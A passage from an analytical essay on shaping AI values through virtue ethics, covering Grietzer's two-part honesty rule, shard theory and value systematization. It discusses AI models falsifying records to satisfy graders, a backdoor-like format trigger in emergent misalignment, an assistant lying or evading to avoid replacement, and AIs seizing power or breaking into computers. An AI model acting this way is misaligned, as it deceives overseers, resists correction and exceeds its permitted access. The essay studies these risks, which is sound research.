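Developers have already begun to describe the character they want their models to have. In its 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks its Claude models to be good and wise, and relies more on judgement than on rules, although it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. One of Ngo's readers called the constitution "very much a virtue ethics document". OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 and, according to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. Within limits that OpenAI sets, models should serve what people value, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of it. This approach is closer than Anthropic's to the obedient AI in Ngo's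 comparison, although OpenAI also wants models to use judgement when instructions don't cover a situation.

These documents state the companies' aims, and a model can learn to recite them without acquiring the dispositions they describe. Training can change behavior a great deal, and the o3 that OpenAI released almost never falsified records in the test where its late snapshot nearly always had. But behavior that looks reformed may have changed only in familiar settings. The GPT-4o models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on a mixture of insecure code and helpful conversations seemed well behaved until someone asked for answers formatted like code. This shows that good answers to ordinary questions are poor evidence of a general disposition. It doesn't show that a company's own character training would fail in the same way, because the researchers used deliberately harmful examples.

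Later training could also damage a good character. One of Ngo's readers argued that reinforcement learning is almost certain to damage virtue, because it weakens any inclination to resist temptation. The snapshots of o3 fit this worry, because the late one was much more willing than the early one to break its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task. But both snapshots come from a single training run, and rewarding a model for keeping promises even when breaking them would have benefited it might have had the opposite effect.

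An average score can hide the kind of local trait that Doris describes. A model that is honest in 99% of conversations but only 20% of coding tasks would still be honest about 95% of the time overall if 95% of its tasks were conversations and the rest were coding. Milgram's method is a better guide to testing for virtue. He kept the screams the same and changed who gave the orders. Researchers can keep the moral reasons the same while changing the format, the time pressure, the person asking and what the grader appears to reward, and see whether the model stays honest.

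## A decision rule for promoting a quality by means that have it

Even a model that passed every test of this kind could face a choice between being honest now and protecting its future honesty. Suppose the assistant with the unfinished analysis knows that its developers will soon replace it if it admits the truth, but that if it lies once, it will stay in service and give a million honest answers. An agent that wanted as much honesty as possible would lie. Peli Grietzer has proposed a way of valuing honesty that would make the assistant refuse to lie but still give it a reason to care about its future honesty. He first described it for a single shard, in *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs* (2023), and later for a whole agent, in *After Orthogonality* (2026), an essay in the online magazine The Gradient.

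Grietzer is especially interested in traits that would make early advanced AI easier to manage, such as transparency and corrigibility (willingness to let people correct it). An AI that tried to maximize its corrigibility over its lifetime would have a reason to seize power, so that nobody could make it less corrigible. It might even kill everyone and replace them with beings who never forced it to trade one good trait against another. If an advanced AI instead had a fixed prohibition such as "never lie", Grietzer expects it would work around the rule or get rid of it. It could also follow the rule without trying to be open.

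### Mathematics and honesty

Grietzer sums up the alternative as "promote x x-ingly", for example by promoting honesty honestly or peace peacefully. One reader compared it to the anarchist principle that people can't end coercion by coercive means.

Grietzer's main example is mathematics, as the mathematician Terence Tao describes it. Good mathematics can mean an elegant proof, a clear explanation or a strong theorem, among other things. Tao observes that work that is good in one of these ways tends to lead to work that is good in the others, and that the best work is part of a larger story that keeps leading to discoveries. So the best way for mathematicians to help mathematics flourish through their work is usually to do excellent mathematics. Grietzer thinks it is artificial to ask whether a fine theorem is valuable in itself or as a means to later theorems.

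He calls mathematics a practice, meaning a network of actions, habits, standards and resources in which actions that meet the standards tend to cause more such actions later. This tendency doesn't define good mathematics. A healthy tiger and a healthy person both tend to be healthy five minutes later, but we can still tell the tiger from the person.

Doing good work and promoting it also don't always go together. Grietzer imagines a billionaire who will give $100 billion to mathematical research if Jacob Lurie, a leading mathematician, does some long division by hand. The long division would then do more for mathematics than any theorem, but it wouldn't be excellent mathematics.

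Limiting oneself to good work also makes it easier for others to find one's mistakes. A scientist convinced of a theory could spread it through propaganda, bribery or fraud, and Grietzer cites an argument by the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright that scientists devoted to maximizing truth would do such things. If the scientist tries to spread the theory only by publishing good research, other scientists can check it. The future of science then depends on what survives their checks rather than on one person's opinion of where science should go.

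Unlike mathematics, honesty has no subject of its own, because people can do almost anything honestly or dishonestly. Grietzer still treats it as a practice. An honest person cares about being honest in the future and about other people's honesty, but tries to promote both only by honest means. This often works, since people give someone they trust more chances to be honest and may become more open themselves.

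### The two-part rule

Grietzer turns the formula into a rule for choosing actions. Each possible act a gets an honesty rating, h(a). The value of the act is

U(a) = f(h(a)) + g(E[H given a])

Here H is the total honesty of everything the agent does later, and E[H given a] is the total it expects if it takes action a. Both f and g have upper limits, and the limit on g is lower. Grietzer gives no numbers, so suppose that f can't exceed 10 and g can't exceed 3. If we count H in fully honest answers, one suitable curve is g = 3H / (H + 50).

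The assistant has three options. It can lie and stay in service. It can admit that the analysis is unfinished and give about 25 more honest answers before its developers replace it. Or it can admit the problem a little less fully and use the time it saves to set up a log that lets people check its work. In that case, the developers keep it longer and it gives about 250 honest answers.

| Act | Honesty now (at most 10) | Later honest answers | Value of later honesty (at most 3) | Total |
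|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie and stay in service | 2 | 1,000,000 | Just under 3 | Just under 5 |
| Admit the problem | 9 | 25 | 1 | 10 |
| Admit it and set up the log | 8.5 | 250 | 2.5 | 11 |

The assistant sets up the log, giving up half a point of honesty now for 1.5 more points later. Even if the lie led to a billion honest answers, it would still score less than 5, whereas an agent that simply added up honest answers would choose it.

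With these limits, the agent never gives up 3 or more points of present honesty, whatever it expects in return, but it will make smaller sacrifices. Suppose the assistant could also give an evasive answer, worth 7.5, that would keep it in service for a million more answers. The total would be just under 10.5, second to the log but ahead of the plain admission. Without the log, the assistant would give the evasive answer to avoid being replaced. The rule therefore limits the motive for self-preservation but doesn't remove it, which is awkward for a proposal partly meant to produce corrigible AI.

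Grietzer also mentions a fuller version of the rule, with a third part for the honesty of all other agents. This version would fit his description of honest people better, because the two-part rule counts only the agent's own acts.

### When honest acts lead to more honesty

The rule works well only if the agent usually has an option like the log. Grietzer calls this the material efficacy condition. For honesty, the condition is that some very honest acts almost always also do a lot to promote later honesty. The most honest act doesn't have to be the one that promotes honesty best.

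When the condition holds, an agent that refuses to lie loses little future honesty. In unusual cases, such as a choice between one lie and a million honest answers, it may lose a lot. Grietzer thinks we should want it to accept the loss. We know fairly well what it means for an AI to be honest with someone here and now, but an agent that tried to maximize future honesty would probably end up maximizing something we wouldn't recognize as honesty.

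Whether honesty meets the condition depends on the world as well as the agent. If developers replace every model that admits a failure, honest models will disappear however much they value honesty. Developers who want honest AI would therefore have to treat honest admissions well during both training and deployment.

### Why reinforcement might favour such values

According to The Gradient's essay, rewards and natural selection constantly put pressure on an agent's values, and a value should withstand this pressure best when the agent promotes it by acting in accordance with it. Credit assignment reinforces the habit behind a successful act, whatever larger purpose the act served. Successful honest acts therefore strengthen the habit of honesty, while a successful lie strengthens the habit of lying even if the agent told it for the sake of future honesty.

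Grietzer's example is a democratic government that sets up a secret police force to kill enemies of democracy. The government gives the police more money whenever they convincingly report finding an enemy. The police may grow until they distort the government's efforts to promote democracy. An AI that uses any means to reach its goal could build up parts of itself that go wrong in the same way. An AI that cares about acting honestly can apply that standard to every part of itself, including the parts that look for information or draft plans.

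That is a good reason to think ruthless means endanger the agent that uses them, but a weaker reason to expect training to produce virtues, because bad qualities can promote themselves too. An agent that gains power by seeking it gets more opportunities to seek power, and rewards may strengthen the habit, as Turner predicted in his essay on intrinsic power-seeking. Grietzer acknowledges that some forms of "anti-excellence" also spread themselves.

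Training also has to reward honesty. If it rewards only finishing the task, it may damage honesty, as a reader of *Aligning to Virtues* feared and the snapshots of o3 suggest.

In 2023, Grietzer made the more cautious claim that if an agent already had a value with the two-part form, was still learning, and was no more capable than a person, the value could grow strong without becoming dangerous. He expected that shards that only forbid things couldn't grow this way. He didn't know whether ordinary reinforcement would produce a value with the two-part form, even for a suitable quality, and thought it might take unusually sophisticated rewards or some feature of human life.

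### Four conditions for training

An appendix to *After Orthogonality* describes how developers might train for such a value. They would reward honest acts, with a ceiling on the total reward, and would probably use a language model to rate how honest each act was. Grietzer lists four conditions for this to work:

1. The rating has to pick out a natural enough category that rewarding some honest acts makes the model more likely to act honestly in new situations.
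2. Honest acts may require skills or resources that a power-seeking agent would gather faster. If so, some honest acts must usually make up for this by building skills or resources that are useful for honesty.
3. For every ability that developers need to reward, the model must be able to keep improving at it while also becoming more honest.
4. A successfully trained model must help developers build a better rater, one that human experts think captures honesty more accurately, and developers must be able to repeat the process.

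The first two conditions also appear in the 2023 essay. The third condition there required the value to keep developing itself so that it doesn't lose out to other shards. Grietzer thought this would follow from the first two. A footnote in the essay raised the need for compatibility with other abilities, which became a separate condition in 2026.

Some evidence on the first condition is encouraging. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Behavior improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. This suggests that rewards can strengthen some good traits broadly. It doesn't show that the models would refuse to tell a lie that would lead to more honesty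 later, and that refusal is what distinguishes Grietzer's rule from a general preference for good behavior.

Grietzer illustrates the second condition with someone who wants to be a great stage actor. They could become president of the United States first, since great directors would then be eager to work with them. Or they could start in a regional theater, act well, and gradually attract better directors. The theater route works because acting well builds skills and a reputation that help with acting, though they are less useful for other purposes than being president. An honest AI might likewise build a reputation for telling the truth. But money and computing power help with nearly everything, including honesty, so it isn't clear that being honest would usually promote honesty as well as acquiring those resources would.

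The third condition is very demanding, because it covers every ability developers need and sets no limit on how much those abilities must improve. Grietzer gives the example of an engineering manager who could become more effective by being ruthless but could also learn the many techniques that work for a nice manager. Even if such a path exists, training may not follow it. In the promise test, o3 could have kept its word and reported that it couldn't finish, but the grader it imagined would have failed that answer.

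Repeating the process, as the fourth condition requires, could correct a poor idea of honesty or reinforce it. If the first model classifies technically true but misleading answers as honest, the rater built from it may reward more of them. Experts would have to notice this error before the next round.

### Whether the agent still maximizes

An agent that follows Grietzer's rule picks the act with the highest total, so it is still a maximizer in the formal sense. The Gradient's essay concedes that such agents can count as expected-utility maximizers, though with an unnatural-looking utility function. Grietzer distinguishes them from ordinary consequentialists by comparing two complete histories of the world that differ only in whether the agent performed a certain act. A consequentialist would value the two histories almost equally. Under the two-part rule, replacing the plain admission with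 the lie, with all else the same, would lower the total by 7 points out of a possible 13.

The agent is therefore not an outcome maximizer. The rule is also more informative than the function in Shah's recipe, which can describe any behavior. The rule predicts that an agent will refuse a serious lie no matter how much later honesty the lie would bring, and this prediction could turn out to be false.

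However, the rule gives the agent different preferences on different days. Suppose that a lie tomorrow would lead to a thousand extra honest answers next week. Today, that lie is only one bad answer in a long future, so the agent would like its future self to tell it. Tomorrow, the lie will count as the present act, so the agent will refuse. This gives the agent a reason today to arrange for the lie, perhaps by handing the conversation to a program that will tell it. The agent will refrain only if arranging the lie also lowers its honesty rating.

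Competing values are a further problem. In the 2023 version, the rule describes one shard among several, and the honesty shard's scores for any two acts can differ by at most 13 points. A task-completion shard with no upper limit could therefore outweigh it whenever enough tasks were at stake. In the 2026 version, the rule covers the agent's whole utility, which excludes competing values by assumption.

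Steven Byrnes doubts that developers can leave out the competing values. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he considers an AI that has virtue-like motives and also wants some outcome for its own sake. He worries that the desire for the outcome would eventually override the virtue-like motives. An AI that respected social norms, for example, might slowly shift the norms until they allowed what it wanted.

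When a reader recommended Grietzer's formula, Byrnes replied tentatively that people who achieve difficult things usually care directly about the result. He expected that whoever proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, would be intensely curious about why it was true or eager for fame, not just convinced that mathematics was a worthy activity. Grietzer could answer that a mathematician devoted to excellent mathematics would be curious about the hypothesis, since curiosity is part of doing mathematics well. That answer is convincing for mathematics but less so for work such as stopping an epidemic, where people want the result far more than they want anyone to practice medicine excellently.

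### The score and its limits

The honesty rating is a grader of actions, so an agent that wanted high ratings could look for dishonest acts that the grader rates as honest. The upper limit helps a little, because it caps the rating any trick can get. But a maximizer will take any advantage, however small. It would choose a misleading answer wrongly rated 10 over an honest answer rated 9 if both had the same effect on later honesty.

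In *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, Grietzer says that the shard need not contain an explicit rating, because the formula only describes how it behaves. The agent might dislike lying, just as the value-child likes to learn, and so have no rating to pursue. This is a reasonable defense of the agent, but the training plan still uses a language model to rate honesty. An agent that learned to care about its rater would have the wrong motive.

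The theory doesn't determine the limits of 10 and 3 either, and we could choose others to get whatever answer we wanted. But the example is less sensitive to them than it looks. If we raise the limit on later honesty and scale up that column of the table to match, the lie doesn't beat the log until the limit passes 39. If the honest acts would do nothing for later honesty, because the developers shut down any model that admits a failure, the lie wins once the limit passes 7. The exact limits therefore matter most when the material efficacy condition fails, which is also when an AI would be most tempted to lie.

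Another reader called the proposal meaningless or tautological, and feared that any definition of it would be circular. Grietzer replied by pointing to the two-part rule. The rule isn't circular as long as we can judge how honest an act is without first knowing how much honesty it will lead to. We usually can for a lie about an unfinished analysis. It is harder in mathematics, where Grietzer counts a work's tendency to lead to more good work as part of its excellence.

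### How much a practice may take

A practice needs resources, but it is hard to say which ways of getting them are part of the practice. *After Orthogonality* asks whether a mathematician is doing mathematics when she picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines. An AI mathematician might open a programming tool, search for new papers or take over the Earth for its computing power. Grietzer thinks there may be a natural boundary in this range but doesn't claim to have found it.

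Grietzer suggests pairing each practice with support practices, which supply what it needs from outside. Examples include coaching athletes, building offices for mathematicians, and couples therapy. A couples therapist helps a relationship without being part of it, and has standards about how far to intervene. Such standards protect the people a practice supports, but Grietzer admits they may not protect anyone else. He imagines an AI therapist on Mars that looks after one couple's marriage with great care and strips the Earth for computing power so that it can be a better therapist.

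Grietzer's solution is to require agents to carry out every practice kindly, respectfully, honestly and so on. The two-part rule would then apply to kindness as well. Destroying the Earth would score close to 0 for kindness, and later kindness could add at most 3, so ordinary therapy, worth 8, would score much higher. The restraint comes entirely from the virtue, not from the practice of therapy. It also has to be the right virtue, because an AI could announce exactly how it planned to take over the Earth's computers and still get a perfect score for honesty. He leaves open how the virtues fit together, so his rule doesn't determine what an agent should do when kindness and honesty conflict.

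A reader of the essay on The Gradient's newsletter questioned whether human virtues would come naturally to machines. If machines optimize by nature, the formula only requires them to optimize optimally. If they have some other kind of excellence, Grietzer would have to explain why it should resemble kindness or honesty. The reader also thought that training AI in human virtues imposes standards from outside, much as a scientist does when overriding the methods of science for the sake of a theory. This second objection is weaker for language models, which learn from human writing and so begin with human ideas of kindness and honesty. But they learn about cruelty and deceit from the same writing, and the experiments on emergent misalignment show how easily training can bring those out.

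### What an experiment could test

No published experiment seems to have tested the two-part rule. Grietzer has funding for a project, *Virtue ethical rationality and training dynamics*, to test his claims and turn them into guidelines for training language models. In his latest project updates, he reports that experimental work with Joel Lehman is in progress. Gavin Leech, who funded the project, calls it an open question whether developers can yet instill stable loops of this kind.

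Two related studies train models on written principles. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) trains versions of Mistral 7B, a small language model, on consequentialist, deontological, virtuous or subordinate principles. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) also includes a constitution based on virtue ethics. Neither trains a model to weigh present virtue against future virtue as Grietzer proposes.

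A direct test could give a model the chance to tell a lie that would lead to more honest answers later, and vary the number of those answers from ten to a million. A model that maximized total honesty should start to lie once the number was large enough. A model that followed Grietzer's rule should keep refusing to lie, but should be willing to give a slightly less complete answer in return for a large gain in later honesty. A model that treated lying as simply forbidden would also refuse, so to tell it apart from one that followed Grietzer's rule, researchers would need to check whether the model also used honest means to try to stay honest in future.

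## Whether conflict and reflection turn many values into one goal

A model might refuse to lie in every such test and then change its mind after thinking harder about why it refused. Several writers who accept that training builds many contextual values still expect a capable agent to end up with one goal. Their arguments don't all support the same conclusion, because an agent's values can become more unified in different ways.

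The assistant that tells the truth in conversation but invents results in coding environments could become consistent by giving honesty the same weight everywhere. It could become simpler by deciding that honesty and finishing tasks are only ways of being useful, and caring only about usefulness. Or it could become an outcome maximizer, which takes whatever action it expects to produce the most usefulness in the world. An agent can have some of these properties without the others. Someone who never lies is consistent and has a simple value but isn't maximizing any outcome. An agent that maximizes a fixed utility function with a thousand unrelated terms is an outcome maximizer, but its values are complex. The classic arguments about catastrophe are mainly about outcome maximizers.

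### Paying to go in circles

Suppose an agent prefers B to A in one situation and A to B in another. It starts with A. In the first situation, it pays a trader 1 unit of money to swap A for B. In the second, it pays another unit to swap back. After ten rounds of these two trades, the agent has A again and has lost 20 units. Philosophers call this a money pump. The usual argument is that a sufficiently advanced AI wouldn't let anyone do this to it, so it must behave like an expected-utility maximizer.

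But paying to go back and forth isn't always a loss. A commuter pays to get to work and pays again to get home, and ends each day in the same place with less money. Nobody is exploiting the commuter, who wants to be at work during the day and at home at night. The agent is worse off only if it cares just about what it has at the end, and not about having B while in the first situation.

In that case, the agent can avoid the loss by looking ahead. In the tenth round, it can predict that it would swap B back for A as soon as it reached the second situation. It will end up with A whether or not it buys B first, so it keeps A rather than waste 2 units. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the agent pays nothing. It still has no fixed ranking of A and B, since it would have bought B once and kept it if the trading had ended in the first situation.

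The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that people who use the money-pump argument have misdescribed the mathematics. The theorem they cite most often, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. It doesn't mention exploitation. Showing that an agent must satisfy the axioms requires additional money-pump arguments, which rely on assumptions about how the agent will behave.

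Thornley focuses on the completeness axiom, which requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose the egg. If they still have no preference with the extra dollar, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

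A trader could try to exploit this gap. The person starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps them for the album, then swaps the album for the egg without the dollar. Neither swap went against their preferences, but they have lost a dollar. They can prevent this by never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, they would refuse the egg alone. Refusing doesn't go against their preferences, because they didn't prefer the egg to the album. Thornley shows that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent knows which trades are coming, can predict its own choices, and has strict preferences that don't run in a circle. A recent book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends the other axioms with money pumps too, but those arguments assume completeness.

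Thornley's policy doesn't fully answer the argument about the agent with A and B. That agent has no gap in its preferences, since it has a definite preference in each situation, but the two preferences conflict. If it refused to swap back, it would sometimes be acting against what it wants at that moment. Foresight is a better defense, because it stops the agent from buying B in the first place.

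Adam Bales, another philosopher, doubts that protection against money pumps is always worth what an agent gives up for it. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company board. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. If they decide by majority vote, the board's preferences are circular. Many boards vote this way even though companies face fierce competition, which suggests that the danger is small or that the advantages of voting outweigh it. An agent made of shards is like such a board in some ways.

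To run a money pump, a trader has to know the agent's preferences and control the things it wants. Fraudsters usually find it easier to lie, and lies work on expected-utility maximizers as well. Applying expected utility theory to a detailed picture of the world also takes an impossible amount of computation. Bales therefore expects competition to push AI only roughly towards expected-utility maximization, and mostly in situations that come up often or where exploitation is a real risk. We can't infer from this modest pressure to be consistent whether the agent's values will be simple or what they will be about.

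### Values that plan ahead

An agent's values might also compete. Chan lists among shard theory's main claims the prediction that shards which pursue a goal strategically will take control from those that don't. For example, when a value for health keeps a shopper out of the sweets aisle, their craving for sweets never becomes active, so no reward strengthens it. The value for health grows stronger each time it guides a successful plan.

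In Chan's toy model of this, each shard has a score, and the formula from the reach-or-wait example turns the scores into probabilities. Two shards with equal scores each control half of the agent's decisions. If one shard's score rises by 5 while the other's stays the same, the other's share falls to 0.7%.

In this model, though, the two shards compete in every decision. A craving that hasn't been active for years may still be as strong as ever when the shopper does walk past the sweets. For the planning shard to take over completely, something would also have to weaken the shards the agent no longer uses. Chan suggests that regularization, a set of training methods that discourage unnecessary complexity in a network, could do this. He is unsure whether the process would look more like a seizure of power or a merger.

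Even a complete takeover by values that involve planning could leave several values in control, because friendship can involve as much planning as health does. The argument therefore suggests that an agent will have fewer values, each active in more situations, but not that it will have only one.

It also matters which values gain control. In the debate over Turner's diamond proposal, one reader expected these to be the values most closely connected to planning and self-examination, such as a desire to do science or gain power. The reader wants ice cream on seeing it but doesn't think eating it is morally important, and treats the urge as a fact about themselves to plan around. If training gives an AI safety-related values that work like this urge, a reflective AI might plan around them too. This is plausible because an agent uses curiosity whenever it thinks hard, while a value against overreach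 may be active only occasionally.

Another reader replied that self-reflection is a situation like any other, so trainers could reward the AI for reaching good conclusions while it reflects. That might help, but the trainers would have to judge the AI's reasoning about its own values, and an AI that cared about its grader could write whatever conclusion it expected the grader to like.

Some people think shard theory describes only an early stage. One participant in the online discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* had thought that a takeover by planning shards would refute the theory, but then noticed that Chan lists the takeover as one of its claims. They weren't sure whether the theory was still supposed to apply after the takeover. Another participant thought shard theory described animals and current language models fairly well, but expected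 greater intelligence and more reflection to produce maximizers by default, partly because a smarter network could learn to represent reward itself. However, an AI can value reward in many situations without maximizing it, so the prediction about maximizers needs a further argument.

### What bargaining would achieve

Turner gives a reason for an agent's values to become more unified even if no one exploits it. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, the AI has one value for seeing diamonds and another for acquiring them. Nearby diamonds activate the first value, so the AI goes to look at them and misses a brief chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. Acquiring those first and looking at the nearby ones later would have been better for both values. Turner therefore expects the AI to change itself so that its values stop interfering with one another.

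The same thing can happen to the assistant, which gives honesty 80% of the weight in conversation and 20% in coding environments, with the rest going to task completion. Suppose that in conversation it can gain 1 point of honesty by giving up 3 points of task completion. It accepts, because 0.8 × 1 is more than 0.2 × 3. In a coding environment, it accepts the reverse trade, giving up 1 point of honesty to gain 3 points of task completion, because 0.8 × 3 is more than 0.2 × 1.

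| | Honesty | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Trade accepted in conversation | +1 | −3 |
| Trade accepted in the coding environment | −3 | +1 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Each trade looks good when the assistant makes it, but together they leave it worse off on both values. An agent with fixed weights would never accept both trades. It would refuse both if honesty had between 25% and 75% of the weight, and accept just one outside that range.

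This is a better argument for consistency than the money pump, because an agent could easily make such trades in ordinary life. But an agent whose values respond only to the case at hand would never notice the combined loss, so the argument applies only if at least one of the agent's values takes account of what happens in other situations. Also, a very wide range of fixed weights would prevent the loss, so we can't use the argument to predict what the agent will end up caring about.

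Turner thinks that many kinds of shard-based agent would eventually settle on a utility function, but he doesn't find this very alarming because he expects the agent to choose one that serves the values it already has. For example, an agent that cared about dogs and diamonds wouldn't adopt a function if it foresaw that doing so would lead it to fill half the universe with tiny doglike objects and the other half with tiny diamonds.

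One reader worried that the shards might choose the wrong function, that the function might suit the AI but not people, and that competition might force AI systems to unify their values before they were ready. The second worry seems the most serious, because bargaining protects only the values the agent already has.

A compromise can even make seizing power more attractive. Suppose the assistant's weights are more extreme, with honesty at 95% in conversation and 5% in coding environments. Breaking into other computers to finish the analysis scores 0.90 in both situations. The assistant instead admits the truth in conversation and invents results in the coding environment, because each option scores 0.96 in that situation. Now suppose the assistant resolves the inconsistency by giving both values equal weight everywhere. Admitting the truth and inventing results now score only 0.60 each, but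 the break-in still scores 0.90, so the more consistent assistant would break into the computers.

### Resisting change

An agent's existing values may also slow down changes to those values. The AI in Turner's story protects its diamond shard because it expects caring less about diamonds would lead to fewer of them. An agent with many values has the same reason not to simplify them, because dropping any value would lead to less of what that value favors.

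The argument is less straightforward for an agent whose active values depend on the situation. Turner mentions several dangers for such an AI. Training might keep strengthening its power-seeking shard, and the shards active after deployment might differ from those active in training. A shard might also get the AI to rewrite itself while that shard is in control, which Turner calls an "internal coup". Turner thinks the AI might protect itself by limiting how strongly each shard can activate.

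The timing of such protection could matter a great deal. For example, if an AI gains the ability to edit itself while working on code, the values active in coding environments may determine which of its other values survive. If the agent then fixed its values in place, it would become consistent, whether it kept all of its many earlier values or only a few.

### Fitting old values under a new one

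Before recommending virtues as a target for AI, Richard Ngo argued in *Value systematization* (2023) that an agent's values might also come together if it learns to see them as special cases of a simpler and broader value. Scientists do something similar with beliefs, as when they came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity.

Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians begin with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else, then come to care mainly about increasing welfare. Someone who used to value honesty for its own sake may decide that it matters only because it usually increases welfare, and begin to lie whenever lying seems useful. Ngo thinks discussions of shards tend to miss the possibility that a broad value can replace an older one in this way, so he is sceptical when people cite shards as evidence that AI is very unlikely to be dangerous.

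Most cases are less drastic. Someone with many separate worries about damage to nature may come to think of themselves as an environmentalist, and a child who loves winning games may grow into an adult who wants to achieve things on a large scale. Ngo describes a trade-off between simplicity and what he calls conservatism, or preserving the values one already has. He notes that people rarely try to systematize their taste in food, so their moral thinking may be a poor guide to how far an AI would systematize its values.

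Ngo expects training to give AI systems a mixture of good and bad values, which could combine in various ways:

- A value for emotional connection and a value for appearing trustworthy could become a desire for influence over people.
- Curiosity and a liking for new tools could become a desire for power over the world.
- Human morality and a habit of cooperating with other AI systems could become benevolence towards other agents.

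Systematization could make an AI better or worse, and it could be hard to predict which. It might also happen late. Ngo compares this to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election. An AI might not systematize its values until it is in an unfamiliar situation where it is able to seize power.

Training already favors simple solutions to some extent. In a phenomenon called grokking, a network that seems to have stopped improving suddenly gets much better at cases outside its training examples. A common explanation is that it has replaced a complicated solution with a simpler, more general one. Ngo suggests that something similar could happen to values. Trainers might add to this pressure by rewarding an AI for explaining its intentions quickly, which would favor intentions that are easy to explain. The AI might also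 work out which broad value best fits its existing ones, and later training could make that conclusion permanent. But training changes a network gradually, and developers want models that stay reliable, so some pressures also favor conservatism. Ngo agrees that the idea is very speculative.

A reader objected that an agent that cares about X, Y and Z has no reason to switch to caring about W just because W would explain all three. It might use W as a shortcut. For example, someone who loves Alice and Bob might try to improve the whole economy for their sake, but would still love only Alice and Bob. The reader thought that people come to value the broader aim itself because they forget it was a shortcut.

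Ngo replied that the old values are often too vague to preserve. Many people think it is right to save five people by pulling a lever that diverts a trolley towards one person, but wrong to save them by pushing someone in front of it. They may also think that acting by hand or with a lever makes no moral difference. They can't resolve this conflict with their existing rules, but could with a broader principle.

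Another reader suggested that people could resolve the conflict by adding an exception instead of adopting a broader principle, so that one rule wins in cases of this kind and the other wins elsewhere. Experts often work this way. As chess players improve, their rules about how much each piece is worth acquire more exceptions. A third reader answered that chess players do have one overriding aim, to win the game. That makes chess an awkward comparison, but the point about exceptions still holds. An agent with vague values has a reason to make them more definite, but it can do that with a long list of exceptions. We can conclude that its values will become simpler only if we also assume that the agent, or its training, favors simplicity.

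Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. An AI that wants to acquire resources may end up wanting only money if it trains for a long time in settings where money is the only resource. Ngo adds that if an AI merges all but one of its values, the unmerged value will look complicated by comparison, and training might remove it. That would be a problem if the unmerged value was what stopped the AI from overreaching.

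Some people fear that systematization would end in an absurdly simple goal, such as filling the universe with copies of some molecular shape. Ngo doubts this because an AI's earlier values would weigh heavily against such a change. Large networks also have more capacity than human brains, so they have less need to compress their values. Which values count as simple also depends on the concepts the AI uses. If it already thinks about power, intelligence and human flourishing, goals about those could be as simple for it as a goal about molecules.

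Ngo's argument is also relevant to models that, like o3, seem to care about their graders. An AI might systematize its values into a desire for reward, but reward has no clear meaning after training. He therefore expects further systematization to lead the AI towards values that apply everywhere, including values about what happens in the real world. The researcher Paul Christiano suggested that an AI could instead care about reward only on occasions that will be included in its training data. Ngo thinks this goal has too many unclear cases to last.

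Only some broad values would make the AI an outcome maximizer. Utilitarianism usually would, because it adds up everyone's welfare. But someone could systematize dozens of small rules about lying, exaggerating and keeping promises into a general commitment to honesty, which is closer to the virtues that Ngo later recommended.

### How small differences could decide the result

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks that reflection could produce almost anything, because so much depends on how an agent resolves its conflicts. Most people care too much about others to kill a hundred thousand of them one by one, but a person can still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might resolve it by caring just as much about people they can't see, or by deciding that seeing people shouldn't have made them care so much.

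The strongest feeling does not always win when a person reflects on their values. Soares describes someone who loves mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. The enjoyment may not survive reflection, even though it is stronger than the unease.

The result could be sensitive to how much time the assistant spends in each setting. For example, it might settle on a single weight for honesty by averaging its original 80% and 20% in proportion to that time.

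| Share of time in conversation | Fixed weight for honesty | What the assistant does about the unfinished analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | Admits it everywhere |
| 40% | 44% | Invents the results everywhere |

If the assistant's only options are to be honest everywhere or dishonest everywhere, a modest difference in how people use it determines which one it adopts on reflection. Averaging over time is also only one of many methods it might choose.

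Turner replied that the process is less mysterious than Soares suggests. If someone greatly enjoys something and does it often, that is at least some evidence that they will still approve of it after reflection. The pleasure of mocking rivals may not survive reflection because it conflicts directly with kindness and empathy, which are strong and active in many situations. Other values conflict only over resources, which can be divided between them. In Turner's example, an AI that wants both diamonds and staples makes diamonds from one kind of comet and staples from another. He also argued that an AI with a strong diamond shard would reject any utility function it expected to produce no diamonds. He still considers Soares's concern legitimate.

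His reply gives more reason to expect that a strong, widely active value will survive in some form. It offers the least reassurance about values that restrict what an agent does, such as honesty and a dislike of overreach, because these conflict directly with what the agent would otherwise gain.

Other readers tried to settle the question by looking at people, whom evolution shaped to have children. One asked whether people stop having children as they become smarter and more powerful, just because they also acquired values such as curiosity. Another answered that people with more education and income tend to have fewer children, and some prefer to spend their time and money on other things. Most people in rich countries still have children, so the original aim hasn't disappeared, but it has weakened relative to values that once accompanied it. An AI's concern for people might similarly decline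 as the AI gained more options.

### Whether intelligence needs a fixed goal

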